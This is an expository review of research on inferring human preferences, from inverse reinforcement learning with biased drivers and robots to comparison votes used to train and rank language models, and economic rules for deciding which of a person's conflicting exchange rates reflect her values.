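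Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much it matters to model a person's bias correctly. They simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion, and calculated what an observer could infer from their behaviour. An observer who treated a biased person as rational but noisy often did worse than if he had ignored her behaviour and kept his initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person might take a small reward nearby because she never looks far enough ahead to see a large one. The observer would then conclude that she values the large reward little more than the small one.

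An observer who correctly models a person's bias could learn more about their preferences than if the person were perfectly rational. In a driving simulation, four drivers with different preferences merged into traffic in much the same way when they planned seven steps ahead, so an observer learned almost nothing about their preferences. When they planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed swerved off the road to overtake, and the observer could, on average, roughly halve the number of possible preferences.

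Chan and colleagues also found that knowing the type of bias was often enough, even if the assumed strength was wrong. An analyst may therefore not need an exact model of each person, which makes the approach of Evans and colleagues look more promising than Shah and colleagues' results might suggest. But the behaviour was again simulated, and a real person may have several biases that the analyst has not thought of.

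### Options the person never considered

People can overlook whole options as well as attributes. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and never notices a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

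They tested such mistakes on four simulated grids where a person had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. The person chose the best path she had considered, and the robot inferred her preferences from a different list of paths. They measured how much reward the robot lost by using the wrong list. The typical loss was zero, because the robot usually behaved the same way with either list. When both lists included the best path, the average loss was also close to zero.

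The loss was much larger when the best path was on the robot's list but not the person's, and the person had considered some paths that the robot left out. It averaged 2.06 in these cases and was 24.7 in one, although reaching the goal was worth only 2. The robot could infer the opposite of what the person wanted. For example, a job seeker might take a $46,000 job with a 20-minute commute because the only other offer she has seen is worse. If the analyst thinks she turned down $48,000 with a 15-minute commute and $50,000 with a 10-minute commute, he can only conclude that she likes low pay and long commutes.

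Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people considered many options. A longer list is more likely to include the options that the person rejected, and these are evidence against the opposite conclusion. This assumption does not prevent the mistake about the peanuts, where the robot's list included everything the shopper saw plus a better packet that she did not see. The average loss in such cases was 0.23, smaller than in the worst class but still positive. The analyst therefore needs a way to predict what people notice.

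### A driver who ignores ice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, provide such a model for driving. In their account, a driver plans in a simplified version of the world that contains only some of the objects on the road. She then drives in the real world, where the objects she left out can still harm her. The probability that she attends to a particular set of objects C is

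P(C) ∝ exp(expected reward from planning with C − number of objects in C + bias towards C)

The first term makes her attend to objects that affect her plan, and the second penalizes attention. The bias is a weighted count of the kinds of objects in C. Someone who learned to drive in a warm climate might have a negative weight on ice.

In the simplest test, simulated drivers moved across a grid. They gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for hitting a traffic cone and lost 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ended the drive. On ice, they slipped to one side with a probability of 0.4. To see what the model predicts, suppose a driver has noticed everything except one patch of ice, which she could avoid with almost no loss of points. If a slip would send her into a cone, noticing the ice saves her 4 points on average. If it would send her into a parked car, noticing the ice saves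 her 80, because she would also miss the 100 points for reaching the goal.

| Bias on ice | Chance of noticing ice beside cones | Chance of noticing ice beside parked cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| −10 | 0.1% | Almost 100% |
| −100 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The driver with a moderate bias crosses the ice where a mistake would do little harm but avoids it where the harm would be serious. An analyst who looked only at the first patch would think the driver did not mind slipping. In Banerjee and colleagues' example, a driver with a bias of −10 likewise crosses one patch but not another, while a driver with a bias of −100 crosses both and risks hitting the parked cars.

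To estimate the biases, the algorithm considers every set of objects the driver might have attended to. It multiplies the probability of each set by the probability of her actions given that set, and adds up the results. It then searches for the biases that make her actions most probable.

The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,000 simulated drivers, with biases between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each completed 125 drives in 25 scenarios. The algorithm recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but was much less accurate for parked cars. The formula suggests this is because a driver who fails to see a parked car straight ahead loses 200 points, so even a driver with a bias of −50 will notice it and behave like a driver with no bias. Inattention to a serious danger is therefore hard to detect, at least until it is strong enough to cause accidents.

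Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver's behavior by attributing unusual preferences to her. They simulated 100 drives by a driver with a bias of −10 on ice. They then gave the algorithm her true rewards and let it add one bonus for driving on ice and another for driving on ice between cones. It could also adjust the noise in her choices and how much she discounted the future. The best-fitting model drove more erratically than she did and sometimes failed to reach the goal. She crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often, while the model crossed the first and mostly avoided the second.

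This was a single scenario, which the researchers picked to demonstrate the failure. A reward function that could assign a separate bonus to every action would have fitted the drives perfectly, but it would have been useless on any other road. Still, the result shows that a few plausible extra rewards cannot always replace a model of attention.

For a more realistic test, the researchers used ten traffic scenes from a dataset recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths, and a trained neural network drove the remaining car. In each drive, the network could see only one other vehicle, which was determined by three biases concerning the other vehicle's position, its direction of travel and whether it was approaching. The algorithm reliably recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 nine-second drives each, or about 12 minutes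 per driver.

The traffic was real, but the algorithm estimated the attention of simulated drivers, all of whom followed the model it assumed. These drivers fixed their attention at the start of a journey, whereas real drivers shift theirs along the way. The algorithm was also given the drivers' exact preferences, but an analyst studying tradeoffs is trying to learn the preference weights and can only guess at the attention.

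He could combine the two by estimating a driver's attention when her goal is obvious, such as avoiding a collision, and then inferring how she trades time against the risk of a minor skid. As with survey questions that have known answers, this assumes equal attention in both situations. That assumption may not hold, because the model predicts that people pay more attention when more is at stake.

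### Small errors in the assumed model

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how fast error in the inferred weights grows with error in the model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this mathematically. It measures the error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, the inferred and true reward functions rank all ways of behaving identically, and by 0.5 they are almost unrelated.

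Misjudging how noisy the person's choices are does no harm, because it changes the overall size of the inferred rewards but not their ranking. Likewise, in the job example, doubling both weights left the exchange rate unchanged.

Other small mistakes can be disastrous. If the analyst is even slightly wrong about how much the person discounts the future, he cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. Suppose he assumes that she values a reward one step away at 98% of an immediate one. A reward function might give her 980 points for entering a village and take away 1,000 when she leaves a step later. At 98%, the later loss is worth 980 points when she enters, so the two cancel and he cannot rule this function out from her behaviour. But if the true figure is 99%, the function gives the visit a net value of −10 points. A robot that used this function with the correct discount rate would avoid the village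 for no reason. Multiplying both rewards by 100 would raise the false penalty to 1,000 points.

The same holds for mistakes about what the person thinks her actions will lead to. A driver who has not noticed the ice plans as if her car will not slip, so an analyst who assumes she knows about the ice makes this kind of mistake, even if the rest of his model is right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later, more general treatment, reaches the same conclusions and argues that they should apply to most models of behaviour.

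Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. For example, someone who barely cares which of two routes she takes may choose one 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and these figures imply opposite preferences. The result is less alarming than it sounds because an analyst can usually tell when the evidence is that weak.

These theorems seem to contradict Chan and colleagues, who found that a roughly correct model is often good enough. But Skalse and Abate study what could go wrong across all possible reward functions, while Chan and colleagues measured average performance with a few dozen candidates. The analyst can rule out the strange reward for the village by assuming that only minutes and icy bridges matter to the driver. Skalse and Abate agree that such restrictions may help, provided that the true reward function satisfies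 them. This one would introduce a new error if the driver also cared about scenery.

### A hot stove

Sometimes an attribute's weight changes for a good reason. A robot can safely reach across a cold stove but should keep its distance from a hot one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that a person's preference for safety over speed stays the same in both cases, while the importance of distance from the stove changes. They represent this with calibrated features, which adjust an attribute's level to the situation before the weights apply.

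Suppose reaching straight across the stove saves four seconds compared with going around it. The value of a path could be

V = 6 × stove safety − 1 × extra seconds

where stove safety is 1 for the path around the stove and 1 minus the heat for the path across it, with heat running from 0 to 1. When the stove is off, both paths are equally safe, so the robot should take the shorter one. At half heat, going across loses 3 units of value and saves 4. At full heat it loses 6, and the robot should go around. The weights of 6 and 1 never change, but an analyst who ignored the temperature would find that people accept a delay of up to 0, 3 or 6 seconds to avoid the same movement. If he averaged these to 3, his robot would reach across the stove at full heat.

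To learn the adjustment, the robot shows the person two situations and asks in which one it better respects a single attribute, such as distance from the stove. She can also answer that they are the same. These questions don't involve the tradeoff with speed. The robot fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers for each attribute, then asks which situation she prefers overall and learns the weights from those answers.

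The researchers first tested the method with simulated people and a simulated robot arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. How much each attribute mattered depended on conditions such as the stove's heat, the fullness of the cup or the sharpness of the utensil. They compared the method with others that learned only from overall preferences, after the same number of preparatory questions. With 5 to 10 further questions about overall preferences, the method was up to 15% more accurate at predicting which of two situations the simulated person would prefer, and it needed about a tenth as many of these questions to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was smaller when the importance of all three attributes changed with the situation, because the method then had to divide its preparatory questions among them.

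The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the simulated people combined attributes exactly as it assumes. The method also sometimes failed to learn that distance from the stove doesn't matter when the stove is off, which is the simplest part of the original example.

Twelve real people then taught the robot how the importance of two attributes should vary. The attributes were its distance from the stove and its distance from a person while it carried a utensil. Each participant answered 100 questions per attribute and rated what the robot had learned from the first 25, the first 50 and all 100. Ratings were higher after 25 answers than with no adjustment, and higher still after 50, but improved little after that. For distance from a person, six participants wanted roughly the same pattern, while the other six described five different ones, so a single adjustment would have suited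 only about half of them. The study did not test whether the robot could then infer how people trade safety against speed.

### Telling a bias from a real change

A higher weight on distance from a hot stove reflects a higher risk of damage, so the analyst should keep the change in his model. But if a commuter overlooks an icy bridge, the analyst should correct for her inattention, because the ice is just as dangerous whether or not she notices it. Her choices alone may not show whether she overlooked the ice or had less reason to avoid it, because a driver with good winter tyres might cross the same bridges just as often.

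| Change in weight | What is different | What the analyst should do |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the stove matters more when it is hot | The risk of damage | Make the weight depend on temperature |
| Ice matters less to a driver with winter tyres | The risk of skidding | Make the weight depend on the tyres |
| Ice matters less because the driver has not seen it | What she knows about the road | Use the weight she has when she knows about the ice |
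| Distance from a cold stove matters more because it is bright red | How much it draws attention | Remove the effect of colour |

Calibrated features do not make this distinction on their own. If people say that a robot should stay further from a red stove than from a white one, the method will learn that colour matters as readily as it learns that heat does. The analyst can check for this by asking people about pairs of situations that differ only in something that should be irrelevant. The analyst has to decide what is irrelevant, which is fairly easy in the stove example.

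He can tell the person about an attribute she overlooked and see whether she behaves differently. If the commuter still takes the short route after a warning about the ice, she probably does not mind the ice much. But salience theory suggests that a warning could also make her give ice too much weight. In the study by Merker and colleagues, when the robot named one attribute, participants appeared to take less care over the others. It would be safer to tell the commuter about the ice and the travel times together, and to watch which route she takes over the following weeks.

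Facts about the options do not always determine which of a person's preferences an algorithm should follow. Outside the doughnut shop, Alice knows what it sells and remembers the café. The doughnut is closer than it was when she set out, and some people would call that a good reason to want it more. An algorithm can estimate how her weights change as she approaches the shop, but to recommend a restaurant, it must also prioritize either what she wanted when she left home or what she wants at the door.

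## Comparison votes used to train and rank language models

Developers of language models infer what people value from comparison votes, a simpler kind of behaviour than driving. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and votes for the better one. The answers may differ in accuracy, length, tone and risk, but the vote records only which one the annotator preferred.

### From votes to scores

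A reward model is a program that reads a question and an answer and produces a score. Developers fit it by minimising the average of

−log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. This is maximum likelihood for the Bradley–Terry model. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. Raheja and Pochhi give the ideal result of this training as

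new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / λ)

where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. Suppose the original model gives a cautious answer and an overconfident one equally often, and 60% of annotators prefer the overconfident one. The two scores then differ by about 0.4. If λ is 0.2, the trained model will give the overconfident answer about seven times as often as the cautious one. A modest bias in the votes can therefore become a strong habit in the model. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model, but most of them still learn from the same kind of votes.

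A leaderboard applies the Bradley–Terry model to whole language models, giving each one a single score across all the questions people ask. A lead of 400 points usually means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means that the higher-scoring model should win about 64% of the votes between the two. An analyst who wants to learn from these votes how people trade accuracy against tone has to measure those attributes separately.

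### Attributes that are easy or costly to check

Anyone can quickly see whether an answer is long, neatly formatted or confident. Checking a date takes longer, and noticing that medical advice omits a dangerous interaction may require an expert. Xing expects annotators with limited time to judge answers by what is quick to check, and to miss some of the errors and risks that matter most.

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated the weights of such attributes from 115,396 votes on Chatbot Arena, the website whose votes Xing tested for cycles. A language model, rather than the people voting, scored the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 10. The table gives the estimates for a person with average tastes who does not reject both answers.

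| Difference between otherwise identical answers | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 60% |
| With a table against without one | 54% |

In these estimates, one standard deviation of length, very roughly a tripling in these data, adds 0.39 to the log-odds, and lowering the accuracy score from 10 to 6 subtracts 0.41. The average voter was therefore about equally likely to choose an answer that scored 10 for accuracy or one that scored 6 and was about three times as long.

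People may care more about accuracy than this result suggests. They may not have noticed the errors, and answers with serious errors, which are easier to notice, did lose many more votes. The longer answer may also have been more complete. The accuracy scores are uncertain too, because a second model often disagreed with the first about answers in the middle of the scale. Errors in the scores would make accuracy seem less important than it was.

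The weights also varied across questions and users. Accuracy counted for less on questions where the winning answers tended to be long and heavily formatted. About 42% of users preferred answers without a table, and 9% preferred shorter answers. An estimated 16% gave accuracy no weight, but that figure depends on the assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers.

Presentation mattered in French votes as well. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar website run by the French government. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, after they adjusted for other formatting and for which model wrote each answer. The figure fell to 11% when they also adjusted for length and language, since long answers tend to contain more bold text. In the analysis of formatting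 alone, more bold text went with 30% higher odds in votes after a single question but only 7% higher odds in longer conversations. People may rely less on formatting once they have read more, but they also choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

In *compar:IA* (2026), the website's operators acknowledge that longer and more confident answers may win votes even when the information is of similar quality, and that this effect is hard to separate from a genuine preference.

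### Ratings, comparisons and distractor features

Developers can ask annotators to rate each answer separately instead of comparing two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of feedback from people and from GPT-3.5, then checked whether the higher-rated answer also won the comparison. Ratings and comparisons disagreed for 59% of the 500 pairs that people judged and 58% of the 42,000 that GPT-3.5 judged.

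Most of these disagreements were between a tie and a win. Ratings and comparisons favoured opposite answers in only 14% of the human cases and 9% of the model's, but when both human judgements named a winner, they conflicted about a third of the time. Some of this conflict is ordinary inconsistency, since one person's comparison agreed with the majority of three others only 63% of the time. Annotators' reasons suggest that their weights shifted too. In one case, those comparing two answers favoured the denser one, while those rating it marked it down for being dense.

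The form of feedback used for evaluation also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were about 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained model.

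In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) studied how language models acting as judges respond to distractor features, which are attributes irrelevant to what the judge is supposed to assess. After a judge had compared two answers, another model rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewritten answer then won 35% of the time. When the judges scored each answer separately, the same changes reversed the order only 9% of the time.

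A further test counts against the explanation that separate scores are more stable only because they are less sensitive. The judges assessed whether answers followed formatting instructions, which a program could verify. When an answer that broke one or two instructions was rewritten in an assertive tone, the judges often preferred it to a correct answer in comparisons, but their separate scores stayed about as accurate as before.

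People may not respond in the same way as the model judges. A side-by-side display makes a difference in tone obvious, but it can also help a reader notice an error, such as when two answers give different dates for the same battle. In the earlier experiments on joint evaluation, seeing options together led people to give more weight to attributes that are hard to judge alone. Newer models may also be harder to distract than the judges, which were open models from 2024.

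A model asked to pick the better of two answers can name a winner even when the answers are about equally good. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models 29 pairs of good answers and had them compare each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair differed from the model's own majority verdict, and for more than a quarter of the pairs, more than 20% did. When the same models scored the answers separately, the two answers in a pair differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, so verdicts should be more stable when one answer is clearly better.

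### Swapped choices that annotators missed

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether human annotators notice when someone changes their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot answers. After some of the choices, they saw the answer they had selected and had to justify it. On four trials per person, they instead saw the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants did not point out 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

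Psychologists call this choice blindness. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed a different answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Other justifications seemed to draw on the original answer, so some participants apparently remembered part of it but did not object to the swap. In a questionnaire afterwards, some described the swap although they had not reported it at the time.

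The experiment shows that annotators are unlikely to catch a mistake in the record of their votes, and that a written justification may not reveal why they voted as they did. The 91% figure does not establish Wu's broader conclusion that the preferences themselves are unstable, because participants never chose between the same two answers again. They might have made the same choice every time and still failed to recognise a short text they had read once. To measure stability, a researcher would need to repeat the comparison later, without a swap and with the answers' positions reversed.

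The result provides even less evidence about attribute weights, because Wu did not vary the accuracy or length of the answers to see how the votes changed. Someone who consistently gives accuracy twice as much weight as style could miss all four swaps, as could someone who votes at random.

Unstable votes don't necessarily distort the weights, either. If a random 10% of votes are reversed, an answer that should win 73% of the time wins 68%, and one that should win 60% wins 58%. Both log-odds shrink by about a fifth, so the ratio between them hardly changes. In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on votes with some labels reversed. Reversing a random 10% lowered one model's accuracy on new pairs by less than a percentage point. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences in score did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. Mistakes concentrated on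 subtle differences are therefore more concerning than occasional random ones.

Replacing the annotators with language models did not remove the problem. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead told models that the other answer was much better and they should reconsider, most usually switched to it.

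### Votes between related models

Chatbot Arena votes show another way in which the options on offer affect the evidence. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million votes by people on 129 models. They allowed the effect of a difference in score to depend on how closely two models were related:

log-odds of i over j = k × (score of i − score of j)

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for the others, leaving out ties.

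| Relation between the models | k | A predicted win rate of 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 64% |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 63% |
| Same developer, different generation | 1.12 | 61% |

Votes between versions of one model were thus 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, whereas the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%. A smaller set of newer votes showed an effect in the same direction.

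Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between two versions of one model were further from even than the scores imply. This conflicts with a natural prediction from limited attention. Two versions of one model often give similar answers, which ought to be hard to tell apart. If people notice less of the difference, the votes should be closer to even than the scores imply.

One explanation is that similar answers are easier to compare. Someone choosing between two jobs with the same commute only has to compare salaries, but choosing between a better salary and a shorter commute requires a tradeoff. Similarly, two versions of a model may share their tone and layout, so a small difference in accuracy can decide the vote.

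Differences between voters could produce the same pattern. Suppose a new model is better than both its predecessor and a rival by 1 unit of log-odds, and is as chatty as its predecessor but chattier than the rival. It should beat its predecessor 73% of the time. If half of the voters add 2 units for the extra chattiness and the other half subtract 2, it beats the rival with 95% of the first group and 27% of the second, or 61% overall. Votes between the related models are more decisive, although no voter's weights or attention have changed. Bakshi and colleagues could not separate this explanation from an effect of similarity on individual voters.

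People declared a tie in 44% of votes between versions, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Some who declared ties between versions may have missed a real difference, as the attention account predicts, while those who noticed it voted decisively. When Bakshi and colleagues modelled ties explicitly, k for versions fell to 1.21 but stayed above 1. This counts against the idea that similar pairs always produce weaker votes, but it does not refute Xing's more general model, in which attention can take any value for any pair, however similar the answers.

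Correcting for relatedness barely changed the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. No model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one.

It is unclear whether reward models need a similar correction. Developers often train them on pairs of answers from the same language model, which are about as closely related as answers can be. But a reward model compares answers to one question, while the leaderboard pools many questions. Bakshi and colleagues found that human votes on summaries were more decisive when both summaries came from the same model, but only in the full data and not in the training portion alone.

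### Remedies and their costs

Absolute scores are the best-supported protection against distractor features, although the direct evidence comes from model judges. They can also be cheaper. Scoring five answers takes five ratings, while comparing every pair takes ten comparisons. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for about 25,000 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for about 47,000 comparisons, each made in both orders. However, absolute scores lose detail. Tripathi and colleagues' judges gave identical scores to 85–93% of pairs of equal quality, which was correct in that test, but a coarse scale would also hide small real differences. People also use scales differently, so one annotator's 5 may be another's 6.

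If a model judge's verdicts vary at random, a developer can repeat each comparison and take the majority verdict. Yagubyan found that it took 11 repeats, on average, to match the majority verdict from 50 repeats with 95% probability. This multiplies the cost by 11 and does not correct a bias that affects every repeat in the same way.

Ratings of separate attributes could reveal more than a single overall score. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025), three annotators scored each explanation on every attribute, and the researchers averaged the scores to reduce the influence of any one person. They then compared the attributes of the explanations people had chosen with those of the explanations they had rejected. With three annotators and five attributes, a pair of explanations would need 30 scores instead of one vote. Averaging does not help if all three annotators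 miss the same error. The developer also still needs overall choices, or some other source, to determine how much each attribute should count.

Statistical control for style is much cheaper because it uses votes that already exist. The analyst adds the differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds of A over B = score of A − score of B + γ₁ × difference in length + γ₂ × difference in bold text + …

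Each γ measures how strongly a feature is associated with winning, and the scores then represent the differences between models that remain after adjusting for these features. Chatbot Arena introduced this method in 2024. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and language together, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places in the ranking.

Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking reflected ability better than the raw one. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of benchmark results, compared with 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The difference between 0.72 and 0.70 could easily be chance. Style control can remove real quality, since a longer answer may contain something useful and a list may make instructions easier to follow. The researchers sensibly recommend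 publishing both rankings. Measuring how much formatting itself affects votes would require presenting the same content in different layouts.

An average correction also does not account for differences in taste. Fradkin and colleagues used their estimated weights to simulate choosing the best of ten models' answers for each question. Compared with always using the model that was best on average, this won 54% of the time when the choice was based only on the question, and 65% when it was also based on the user's tastes. Personalizing answers this way requires a developer to collect many votes from each user, and these gains come from simulated users.

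Varied pairings prevent a ranking from depending too heavily on a few easy comparisons, as happened in Xing's example with three answers. But results against other opponents do not replace direct votes between related models. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate a win rate to within 3 percentage points, while votes spread over other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points however many people voted. Enough direct votes are hard to collect for every pair, since 100 models form 4,950 pairs and would need about 1.3 million votes.

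A developer who wants exchange rates between attributes also needs pairs that make people trade one against another, such as a short, accurate answer and a longer one with a known error. Two versions of one model may seldom differ this way. Writing and checking such pairs takes more work than collecting the models' own answers.

More time, source documents or expert help should make it easier for annotators to judge attributes that take effort to evaluate. Xing's theory implies that such help is useful only if it increases attention to the relevant difference. When attention is low, the number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the attention multiplier, so doubling attention reduces it by three quarters. Help that doubled attention would therefore save money if each vote cost less than four times as much as before. A developer would have to test whether a particular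 kind of help achieves this theoretical saving, for instance by giving it to a random half of the annotators on answers with known errors. The help could also introduce a new bias. If a program highlights possible factual errors but not dangerous omissions, annotators may give the errors too much weight and overlook the omissions.

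## Deciding which weights count as a person's values

Better questions and better models remove some of the distortions in people's choices, but they do not settle what to do about the conflicts that remain. In the running example, the person could move to an office that saves her 40 minutes a day, for $3,200 less a year. That time is worth $4,800 to her at the $120 a minute implied by her choices, but only $2,400 at the $60 implied by matching. An adviser who knows both rates still cannot say whether the move would make her better off until he decides which rate, if either, reflects her values.

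### Stable preferences and errors

Many economists assume she has one true exchange rate and that at least one of the tasks distorts it. The analyst then tries to work out what she would choose if nothing interfered with her reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification, a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Its best-known advocates, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, define bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

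Some choices are clearly mistakes and don't reflect a person's values. Households often fail to pick the cheapest of several energy tariffs, although the energy is identical, and nobody supposes they like paying more. A commuter who overlooks an icy bridge makes a similar mistake.

An experiment with coffee mugs is harder to interpret. Researchers gave some students a mug and asked at what prices they would sell it. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various amounts of money. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, yet the median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Infante and colleagues agree that already owning a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly. But that does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low, and there is no equivalent of the cheapest tariff to check either figure against.

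A model of the distortion can help decide which weights count, as salience theory did for the two wines. Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein set out a general framework in which choices depend on a person's underlying preferences and on a frame, such as the order of the options. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose a medical use, in which a doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once gave inconsistent answers to a survey about health risks. The doctor would fit a model in which people distort probabilities and give losses extra weight, remove both distortions, and follow the preferences that remain.

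*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) suggests a more general model of error, in which people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Under this model, decisions made after long thought count for more than hasty ones. In the job example, this might favour the matching answer, which takes more calculation. However, a person who starts from the other job's salary and adjusts too little can still give a distorted answer after long thought.

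### Preferences constructed when asked

A person may have no exchange rate between attributes until somebody asks for one. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, argues that people often lack well-defined values and construct their preferences as they answer. On this view, the analyst is like a baseball umpire who believes a pitch is neither a ball nor a strike until he calls it. Slovic developed the view in a 1995 article, and he and Sarah Lichtenstein collected the evidence in *The Construction of Preference* (2006).

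Some of the evidence comes from choices between a large payment in several years and a smaller one much sooner. People chose the sooner payment 74% of the time, but when they stated the immediate sum they would accept in exchange for each payment, they named a higher sum for the later one 75% of the time. The two answers must therefore have conflicted in at least 49% of cases. If people had stable preferences, one of the two answers misrepresented those preferences in each of those cases.

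Tversky attributes most of these reversals to people overpricing the later payment. In this test, people overprice a payment when they name a price for it above a sum they would choose over the payment itself. The test therefore already uses choice as the standard, so its result is not a reason to trust the choices.

People want more pay and shorter commutes in every task, and they seldom choose a decoy that is worse on both. The constructive view is therefore much more plausible about how much pay people will trade for a shorter commute than about whether they want more or less of each. An analyst who accepts this view is partly responsible for the exchange rate he reports, because a different procedure would have helped the same person form a different rate.

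### Ranking only what no context contradicts

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule that works whether or not a true preference exists. A person unambiguously chooses x over y if, in every situation the analyst considers relevant, she never chooses y when x is available. The situations can differ in their ancillary conditions, meaning features that may affect her choice but should not matter to someone deciding on her behalf, such as the wording of the question or which option is the default.

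Bernheim and Rangel distinguish features of an option from ancillary conditions by asking whether a feature would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. Whether a person picked a job or filled in a salary describes how they decided, so an analyst can treat the form of the question as an ancillary condition.

Suppose a third job, D, pays $45,000 with a 25-minute commute, and the analyst counts a matching answer as a choice made under a different condition.

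| Jobs compared | Task | Job she prefers |
|---|---|---|
| A ($50,000, 60 minutes) and B ($46,000, 20 minutes) | Choice | B |
| A and B | Matching | A |
| A and D | Either | A |
| B and D | Either | B |
| A, B and D | Choice | B |

A pays $5,000 more than D, and the 35 minutes that D saves are worth at most $4,200 to her, so she prefers A to D in both tasks. The rule ranks A and B above D but cannot rank A against B, because she prefers A in one task and B in the other. An adviser could tell her to turn D down but not which of the other two to take.

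The same reasoning applies to the office move. The move is an unambiguous improvement if she would gain at both $60 and $120 a minute, and unambiguously worse if she would lose at both. She should accept a pay cut of less than $2,400 and refuse one of more than $4,800. The actual cut of $3,200 falls in between, so the rule doesn't determine whether she should accept it. This shortcut requires her choices to be consistent within each task.

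If the two rates were nearly equal, the rule would leave little unranked and would agree with ordinary economics. In the traffic problem, it leaves many comparisons unranked. For the respondent whose matching answer implied $0.2 million per life and whose predicted choices implied $1.05 million, the rule could not rank any safety measure with a cost per life saved between those amounts.

In Bernheim and Rangel's own three-option example, someone chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. The rule ranks a above b and b above c. It does not rank a against c, because she chose c from the pair but a from the full set. If the analyst had observed only the pairs, the rule would also have ranked c above a, leaving every option ranked below another. Pairs avoid decoys, but an analyst who wants to apply this rule also needs choices from larger sets.

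An option may be best for a person even if she never picks it from the set in question. Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. When there are thirty flavours, buying nothing may be best for her, since that is what she chose, but strawberry may also be best, since she prefers it whenever the decision is simple.

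Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule ranks as many pairs as possible without ever overruling a choice. This is an advantage over purification, which can lead an analyst to replace what someone chose with what the analyst's theory implies. Infante and colleagues, however, call the rule "rather unhelpful" where choices conflict. To resolve more of these conflicts, Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to discard some choices, such as those people made while confused. But analysts can then have the original dispute again, over which choices to discard. One might discard Alice's choice at the door of the doughnut shop because she was tempted, while another might discard her earlier plan because she could not properly appreciate the doughnut from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that analysts cannot tell from patterns of choice which of them is right.

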